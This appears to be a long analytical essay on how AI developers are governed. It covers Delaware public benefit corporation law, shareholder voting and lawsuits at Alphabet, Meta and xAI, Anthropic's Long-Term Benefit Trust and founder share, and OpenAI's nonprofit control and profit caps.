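At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and measures, then assesses the company against them. The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. An AI developer could comply by reporting how many safety papers it published, without revealing what it spent on safety or which tests it skipped.

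Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares. At OpenAI, which is also a PBC but has not listed, 2% would have been worth about $17 billion at its March valuation. Listing therefore makes it much easier for shareholders to sue, whether they want more safety or less. The threshold is set in shares, with no reference to votes, so an investor such as Amazon could apparently qualify with non-voting stock.

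Members of the public cannot sue over how directors strike the balance. Under the statute, directors do not owe people a duty merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The statute also does not appoint a public official to enforce the balance, whereas charitable trust law does, and Pennsylvania's attorney general used that law in the Hershey case. Someone injured by a model might still sue for negligence, but only over the injury.

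Directors also face little financial risk. Delaware law lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In a PBC, a failure to balance competing interests counts as neither for this purpose unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder who sued and won would be more likely to get a court order than money.

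A company can also give up its PBC status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for some changes involving PBCs, according to a guide from AALS (2021). The current statute has no such rule, so the board and an ordinary majority of the votes can usually make the change, unless the charter requires more.

PBC status may make it more expensive to raise money. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios suggested that the status could lead some investors to discount the shares. In the sale described above, however, the status could be valuable because it gives directors a good argument for taking the $100 billion. The statute makes no exception to the balancing duty when a company is for sale, though Delaware's courts have had few chances to rule on this.

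### A delayed model in court

Suppose a developer has a model ready to sell, but tests suggest it could help attackers disable hospital computers. The directors read the results, consult experts and delay the release by six months, which costs $600 million in profit. They believe the delay will reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. As assumed earlier, a disaster would cost the company $100 billion and society as a whole $1,000 billion.

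The delay costs shareholders $600 million and saves them $200 million in expected losses, leaving them $400 million worse off. It saves people outside the company $1.8 billion in expected losses, not counting what customers lose by waiting.

If the developer is an ordinary company, a shareholder with a handful of shares can try to sue on its behalf. She would normally have to show first that it was pointless to ask the directors to bring the case themselves. Even if she showed this, she would almost certainly lose. The business judgment rule applies because the directors were well informed and had no personal interest in the delay. If the minutes record that an attack on hospitals could drive away customers and bring years of lawsuits, that is a rational business purpose, and the judge will not check whether those losses really add up to $600 million.

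She would have a better case if the minutes recorded that the delay would cost shareholders $400 million and that the directors chose it anyway for the public's sake. She could then cite *eBay v. Newmark* to argue that the directors had stopped trying to benefit shareholders. The directors would reply that that case concerned a takeover defence. The outcome is hard to predict, so a careful lawyer would advise the directors to record only the business reasons.

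In a public benefit corporation, the candid minutes would be the directors' best evidence, because a person of sound judgment could easily accept a $400 million loss to shareholders to spare everyone else $1.8 billion. The shareholder could sue over how the directors balanced these interests only if she held enough shares to meet the legal minimum.

Now suppose the PBC's directors read the same test results and released the model immediately because they thought the company needed the revenue to pay for later safety research. A pension fund that preferred the delay could sue, but the court would show the directors the same deference, and the fund would probably lose. The hospitals could not bring this claim unless they owned shares.

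Public benefit corporation (PBC) status would change the result of a shareholder lawsuit only in the unusual case where directors admit that safety will cost shareholders money. It may have a larger effect before anyone sues, because directors can discuss harm to outsiders openly without presenting every precaution as good for profits. But a shareholder with enough votes can replace the directors without going to court, so ownership usually matters more than PBC status.

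### Four developers with different owners

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still owns all of it. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power, so it had little to bargain with. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

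Outside investors cannot easily change Google DeepMind's safety budget either. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 53% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists the asset manager BlackRock as the largest outside holder, with 2.5%.

Meta develops AI inside the main company, where its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has about 61% of the votes. He could ignore investors who wanted safety cuts, but employees and investors who want more safety can't appeal to anyone above him. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Zuckerberg overruled staff who objected when Meta loosened its chatbots' safeguards to attract more use. Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, was campaigning against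 Meta's board at the time.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the PBC. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, so a company can evidently drop a legal commitment to the public more than a year before most people find out. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's public shareholders can sell if they dislike how xAI handles safety, but they cannot outvote Musk.

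Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. They planned to build a safe superintelligent system before selling anything, and said their business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in about $3 billion over the next year, at valuations of up to $32 billion.

These investors were evidently willing to wait, although they may have been betting on Sutskever's record more than on safety. The terms of their investment are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has legal protection or depends only on its investors' patience. Patient investors could not stop Gross from leaving for Meta in mid-2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company. In November 2025 Sutskever said that the company might release systems gradually after all, partly because he thought the world would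 benefit from seeing powerful AI before it became even more powerful.

### Shareholders who ask for more safety

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting. The results are usually advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote, but a large vote in favor embarrasses directors who have to stand for election.

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 7.6% of the vote in 2026, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024.

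Founders' votes reduce these figures at Alphabet and Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how other shareholders voted by excluding all the ten-vote shares. The newsletter writer corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, excludes only Zuckerberg's. Both estimates assume that the excluded shares were all voted against the proposals. For comparison, the table includes proposals to give every share one vote.

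| Company and proposal, 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without the excluded shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
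| Meta: report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Amazon: report on AI, data centres and climate targets | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Founder control does not explain why the AI proposals failed, since none would have passed even with the founders' shares excluded. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power, but most did not support these reports. No founder holds a majority of the votes at Amazon, and its best-supported AI proposal still won less than a fifth of the vote.

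These votes are a poor measure of what investors think about catastrophic risk, because none of the proposals asked for tests of dangerous capabilities or a minimum safety budget. Some investors may also favour safety but vote against a particular report because they think it would be useless. Glass Lewis concludes that shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

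Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none reached a vote. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped reviewing most requests to exclude proposals that season. A year earlier, it had agreed with Amazon on only five of twelve requests.

Meta's shareholders asked for better protection of children years before the company agreed to provide it. In one proposal, which appears in PRI's *Child safety online at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, they asked for targets and figures that would show whether children were being harmed less. By their supporters' count, such proposals won a majority of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 2024, but Zuckerberg's shares were enough to defeat them.

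The 2026 proposal was different because it concerned executive pay. Proxy Impact argued that child safety had become a financial danger. A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, a Los Angeles jury had awarded $6 million after finding both Meta and YouTube negligent, and a Delaware court had ruled that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims. According to Proxy Impact, Meta's shares fell 8% after the verdicts. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion, so the fall erased roughly $120 billion, far more than the juries awarded. Investors seem to have feared many more such cases, though other news may have contributed to the fall.

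Yet shareholders rejected the proposal at the 27 May meeting by 4.8 billion votes to 169 million, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Without Zuckerberg's shares, about eight in nine of the votes for or against would still have been against it. Shareholders may have worried about the lawsuits but doubted that a report on executive pay would help.

Three months later, Meta settled with the states suing it over harm to children. It denied their allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) gives a higher total in its title and adds that Meta will pay in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions.

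Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access overnight, unless a parent lifts the restrictions. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company and may report to the states' attorneys general. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit falls to one hour. This partly addresses the problem of competition, because Meta takes on the strictest rules only if its rivals act too.

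The shareholders who had warned Meta about child safety were right that the issue would become expensive, but the states' lawsuit achieved far more than their proposals had. Even $17 billion is about 1% of Meta's value, and $1.7 billion a year is less than 1% of its annual revenue, so a shareholder who cared only about money might reasonably have decided that stronger protection was not worth the lost advertising.

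Investors can have more success in court when a company has ignored a clear legal obligation. Pension funds with small stakes sued Meta's directors, accusing them of disregarding a 2012 privacy agreement with a federal regulator. Meta had paid a $5 billion penalty over the same matter in 2019. The directors settled on the second day of the trial in July 2025, and their liability insurance was expected to cover the cost, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*. The business judgment rule gives directors much less protection if they knowingly let a company break the law. A law requiring specific safety tests would therefore give shareholders concerned about safety a much stronger case than the PBC balancing duty does.

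In 2025 Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations by agreeing to spend $500 million on legal compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. Alphabet's board later cited that committee, which met once in 2025, as a reason to reject a proposal on AI oversight.

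## Anthropic's trust and founder share

At Meta and Alphabet, founders with most of the votes choose the whole board. Anthropic's founders also have most of the votes on general shareholder matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave its trustees no financial stake in the company. The founders' voting power dates from the November 2026 listing.

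### The 2023 design

Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI might do unusually great harm to people who have no contract with its developers. Customers and suppliers can bargain over price, but the general public cannot charge a developer for putting it at risk. Anthropic also pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have reason to put shareholders first. Public benefit corporation status lets directors consider other people's interests but doesn't make directors accountable to those people. Anthropic therefore wanted a trust so that someone other than investors would choose some of the directors.

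Anthropic gave the power to elect and remove certain directors to a purpose trust, which holds it through a special class of stock, Class T. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and this one has the same purpose as the company. The trustees were to elect one of the five directors at first, then a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the arrangement. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It increased the trust's power gradually because it reasoned that a young company works better with few people to satisfy, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effect on society grows.

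Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they don't need investors' votes to stay, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. The short terms also let trustees quickly drop a colleague they find difficult, which could be good or bad for safety depending on their reasons.

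Investors received two safeguards in return. Those who bought shares in Anthropic's third main funding round or later could elect their own director. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" because the design was untested and it expected to get some of it wrong. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

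### What critics feared and what the charter showed

Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued on the forum LessWrong that the trust might therefore be powerless. If a few large shareholders could reach the threshold together, they could rewrite the trust as soon as the trustees opposed them, and trustees who knew this might never do so. Amazon and Google were the most likely candidates, having supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic raised over the previous year, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Amazon's stock carries no vote, so it should not count towards a supermajority of votes.

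More evidence came from Anthropic's charter, which the company must file with the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) examined the version in force just before the listing and found no clause that lets other shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several share classes. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October 2026. Morley and colleagues had described a single set of amendment rules for both the trust agreement and the charter, so Anthropic may have since removed those rules from the charter.

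The charter therefore addresses only part of the criticism. Shareholders apparently could not abolish the trust by changing the charter alone, but Anthropic and its lawyers have confirmed that they could do so another way. Loops also found references to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

Vacancies weakened the trust more visibly than any override did. In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis (Asia Today, *클로드 개발사 앤트로픽, 제약사 노바티스 CEO 이사 선임…AI·건강 시너지*). By loops's count, the trust had then appointed four of the seven directors. Its other two appointees were Jay Kreps and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

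Kreps resigned a month later, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the vacancy was enough to keep the trust's directors from outvoting Dario Amodei and his allies, even though the trust had the right to a majority.

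### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights for the listing. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
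| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon cannot vote, but if it sold its stake on the market, the new owners could. Employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, and the Class E shares expire when the founder share does.

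Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects about 70% of the company's directors. The family owns stock in the company and can profit from it, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest to protect.

The founder share, Class F, is a single share whose voting power adjusts to the total votes of all other shares. If the other shares carried 10 billion votes in total, it would carry about 10.04 billion. Anthropic can therefore sell any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' majority.

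Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* (2026). With all seven in place, four people can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes while owning no more than about 7% of the company. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic told Dina it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

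A founder can lose this vote by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, or if the others remove him or her for cause. The founder share starts to expire once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. When three members remain, any two of them could direct the 50.1%. If the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei were both among the three, they could do so without the third. The provision for successors could also keep the arrangement going long after the original founders have left.

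Once the founder share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups of similar size. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that each group will serve for three years. Companies have long used such staggered boards to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections at several annual meetings to replace the whole board.

Staggering would add little while the trust still chose a majority, because a buyer with every Class A share could never elect more than three of the seven directors. It would matter more if the trust's stock had also lapsed, a possibility that Anthropic provides for in its filing. Directors would then still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. A takeover bidder could not easily sue its way past them either. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that public benefit corporations need not get the highest reasonable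 price when they are for sale, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

A staggered board could also make it slower for the trust to replace directors. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders may remove a director from such a board mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Disagreement about safety spending would probably not qualify. Unless Anthropic's charter exempts the trust from this rule, the trustees could have to wait up to three years to replace a director who disappointed them.

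### How many directors the trust elects

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, according to Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, carried by The Straits Times. The holders of Class F and Class A shares together elect the other three, who are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a director Anthropic had not yet named. Because the founder share carries a majority of those votes, the founders can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder objects.

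Private investors thereby lost the seat they had won in 2023, which Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital had held. Anthropic might still choose an investor for the unnamed seat, but investors could no longer require it to do so.

The trust's fourth seat is less secure than the other three. Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove the Class T directors, and thezvi describes one of their seats as "trickier" than the rest. If the board's nominating committee has to consent to that director, the founders have some influence over the choice, because Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on the committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual requirement that members be independent of management.

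The best count is therefore four seats for the trust, three of them undisputed. Three directors are a minority, so if someone else could block the fourth appointment, they could cause the same deadlock that followed Kreps's resignation.

### A dispute over the safety budget

Suppose Anthropic's managers halve the budget for testing whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon. They move the staff and chips to the next product release, and the trustees object.

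The trustees first have to find out about the cut. They receive advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, but a cut to the testing budget probably isn't one of them. They can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. Neither reason would justify withholding a testing budget. But trustees who don't suspect a cut may not ask, and if they receive only a total for safety spending, they could miss it. They would do better to request a breakdown of staff, money and computing power every quarter.

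The board might learn of the cut sooner through its safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust apparently put both on the board. They could question managers about the cut and raise it with the full board.

The trustees also have to decide whether a budget dispute falls within their role. In 2023, Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It did expect the trust to make sure leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, so a dispute over cuts to testing models for weapons risks fits that role well. A slow decline in spending on alignment research would be harder to classify, since managers could present each year's cut as routine budgeting.

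If the trustees object, they can first try to persuade Anthropic's leaders, whom they advise on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. But they cannot restore the money themselves, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Only the board can do either. The four directors from the trust could outvote the other three, but the trustees cannot tell them how to vote, because directors owe their duty to the company and must use their own judgment.

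Suppose one of the four agrees with the managers, so the board backs the cut by four votes to three. The trustees can remove that director and elect someone else. They could do this in a day, because Delaware lets shareholders act by signing a document instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The trust holds all the Class T stock, so it would not have to persuade other shareholders.

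In practice, the trustees would need a replacement ready before removing a director. If they removed one and left the seat empty, the vote would be three against three, and the chief executive would decide it if the old rule on ties still applied. If they removed all four, only the three directors elected by the founders would remain. Finding qualified candidates who have no conflicts of interest and are willing to oppose management could take months. By then, the testers might have left and the company might be selling the untested model.

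The trustees may also disagree with each other. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in late October 2026, so if the trust acts by majority, two trustees could block the other two.

Managers would also have some strong ways to resist. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive for refusing to restore the tests, he would remain a director, because the founders and Class A shareholders elect that seat. His fellow founders could threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023. Anthropic told investors at the time that it was safe from such a crisis, but the trust's voting rights then started with one director out of five. Now that the trust elects four out of seven, its directors could dismiss the chief executive in a single vote, but they would need the evidence and staff support that OpenAI's board lacked.

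The trust agreement also lets Anthropic enforce the trust in court, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public. The people best placed to sue the trustees therefore have money in the company, and they seem more likely to complain that the trustees did too much for the public than too little.

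### Founders and employees against the trust

Thezvi goes further and concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. If so, the managers in this dispute could try to change the trust itself and might not need to threaten anyone.

The founders cannot change the trust without its consent using their 50.1% vote alone, because that requires a supermajority. Their vote applies to matters put to shareholders generally, but not to the election of the trust's directors. The size of the supermajority determines how much support they need from other shareholders, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers stated it in their accounts of the 2023 design. The next table shows what three possible thresholds would mean if the founder share counted in the usual way.

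| Votes required | Further votes the founders would need | Part of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 16.6% of the total | One third |
| 75% | 24.9% of the total | Half |
| 85% | 34.9% of the total | 70% |

The founders' personal shares would supply some of these votes. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven, including some options and shares they have not yet received. Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares at the first day's close, including non-voting shares. If the founders held all their listed shares outright, these would add at least 6 percentage points to the 50.1%. The founders would still need other shareholders' votes to reach two thirds, and staff who own Class A shares are likely allies.

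The employees' Class E shares could make this much easier, depending on which matters they cover. If a separate vote of Class E shares could replace the investors' votes, the founders would not need any outside shareholder's support. Most of the deciding votes would then belong to the staff who had pledged the most stock to charity. Less of their personal wealth depends on the share price than that of colleagues who kept everything, so they might be more willing to support costly safety work. But the founders also run the company that employs them, which might make them reluctant to vote against the founders.

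Under either version, the founder share has changed what the failsafe does. In 2023 it protected investors against trustees who went too far. Now, if the founder share counts towards the supermajority, all the other shareholders together have 49.9%, which is short of even a bare majority, so investors can no longer overrule the trust without the founders. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, relayed a warning from Harvard Law in June 2026, about three months before reporters learned of the founder share. A veto by outside investors looks much less likely since the listing, but the founders and their staff could still decide to weaken the trust.

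### Dependence on the founders

The structure is very strong against ordinary investor pressure. An activist fund like the ones that targeted Etsy could buy Anthropic's shares and complain, but it could not replace any director without the founders' or the trust's support. Anthropic warns that unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors will be harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also warns that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

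Anthropic justifies giving the founders this power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have worked together for years and left OpenAI together. Spreading the vote among seven people is also safer than giving it to one, as Meta and SpaceX do, because a reckless founder would need three others to agree. Anthropic can point to some costly choices under their leadership. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The second choice may also have been good business, since it let the company concentrate on more profitable products.

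However, the founders have a large financial stake. Each one's listed shares were worth more than $20 billion at the first day's close, and each would keep more than $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged to charity. In the earlier model of the safety budget, a founder who cared only about her wealth would spend less on safety than was best for society, even if she never sold her shares. The founder share removes the pressure to please short-term shareholders, but it doesn't correct this underspending, which the founders would do only if they cared about more than money.

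The trustees are supposed to protect safety spending when the founders don't. They have no financial stake, so they lose nothing personally when a delayed release lowers the share price. But they act through directors, who may have more to lose. Anthropic observed in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. If it pays the trust's directors that way, the trustees will be relying on people with a financial interest in the share price.

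### The trustees' expertise and the trust's secrecy

Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Of those five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is still a trustee. The other trustees in October 2026 were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

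None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Stubbs comes closest, as he has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that relies on AI models and advises the American government on technology. Thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it has chosen are not known mainly for AI safety work either. When it appointed Hastings, Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society.

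There is a reasonable case for these choices. Trustees mainly pick directors, and Bernanke knows a lot about running an institution that must resist pressure for quick results. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must test products for years before selling them. Trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which might include outside specialists to examine a safety budget.

But someone has to notice that a specialist is needed. A manager could replace a slow test for biological weapons with a cheaper one and call the change an improvement. A trustee who knew the field would ask what the cheaper test misses, while one whose experience was in chairing other boards might accept the explanation. At least one trustee and one member of the safety and risk committee should be able to challenge Anthropic's researchers on technical points. The trust had a vacancy when Stubbs joined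 and could have filled it with someone able to do this.

Withholding the documents is harder to defend. Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. That explains why it kept the power to amend the rules, but not why outsiders can't read them. Privacy might make sense for personal details or a security emergency plan, but the majority needed to rewrite the trust is neither. Loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement before the listing, partly because the public has an interest in knowing who controls powerful AI systems.

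Investors would also benefit from publication, because they too are guessing how much power the trust has. The trustees might gain the most, because a manager who knows that the trust can be rewritten within a week has little reason to take their objections seriously. If the override needed 85% of the votes and months of notice, publishing those terms would make the trustees' threats more credible without giving them any new powers.

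## OpenAI's nonprofit control

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses OpenAI's directors, much as the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's. More of the foundation's terms are public than the trust's, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated many of them and announced the results in October 2025. The foundation also has a committee that can stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation's directors are mostly overseeing a board they belong to.

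### The 2019 cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019) announced that it had created a for-profit partnership to raise the billions of dollars it would need for computing power and staff.

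The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and staff signed agreements accepting that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own part of the partnership. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

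The partnership also capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. If Khosla's $50 million investment would otherwise have paid $7.5 billion, for example, Khosla would have received $5 billion and the nonprofit $2.5 billion.

An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit but can still lose everything. Suppose Khosla's stake is worth exactly $5 billion when managers propose to rush out a new model. The release has a 90% chance of raising the company's value by half and a 10% chance of destroying it. Without a cap, the gamble would raise the stake's expected value to $6.75 billion, so an investor who cared only about money would support it. With the cap, the expected value would fall to $4.5 billion, and the same investor would object.

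The cap has no such effect on an investor whose stake is worth far less than the cap. If the stake were worth $500 million, the gamble would raise its expected value to $675 million with or without a cap. A 100x cap therefore leaves the profit incentive intact for years.

Lower caps on investors' returns take effect sooner, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100x cap did not apply to it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also loosened the rule so that the 100x cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

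The cap also shifted some of the incentive to rush from investors to the nonprofit. In the example, the nonprofit would gain $2.5 billion if the rushed release succeeded. Its directors could not keep that money but might want it for good causes.

OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion. If later share sales had reduced Khosla's stake to 1% of the company, it would have been worth $5 billion. Its actual size is not public, but OpenAI may have removed the caps just before they would have limited the earliest investors' returns.

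### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. The final plan turned the partnership into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

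The foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. Staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. All now own ordinary stock with no limit on returns.

The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for a much larger share of the value up to that point. Its earlier stake was about 2%, according to 2023 reporting cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and lawyers against the loss of nonprofit control. OpenAI has not published all the caps, so the next table assumes they would have taken effect once the company was worth $2 trillion. The table excludes the effect of later share sales.

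| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part with caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3,040 billion | $1,300 billion |

Under this assumption, the foundation is better off than it would have been with the caps, unless OpenAI becomes worth more than about $2.65 trillion. The caps would have given the public far more if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI expected in 2019.

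The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. The number of shares is not public. *Not For Private Gain* says the warrant may give the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. It also says the tenfold rise must happen within 15 years, whereas OpenAI describes a test after 15 years. If OpenAI's description is right, a delay of a few months this year would hardly affect the warrant.

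Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep such a system off the market. The licence now includes AGI and runs to 2032. The nonprofit can still hold a model back for safety reasons, but it has lost its general right to decide what happens to AGI.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them at any time. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can elect directors.

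Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share voted, and stakes were as they stood in October 2025, they would need about 90% of the votes outside the foundation to remove a director it supported, which would be impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors who removed a director for being too cautious might get someone equally cautious.

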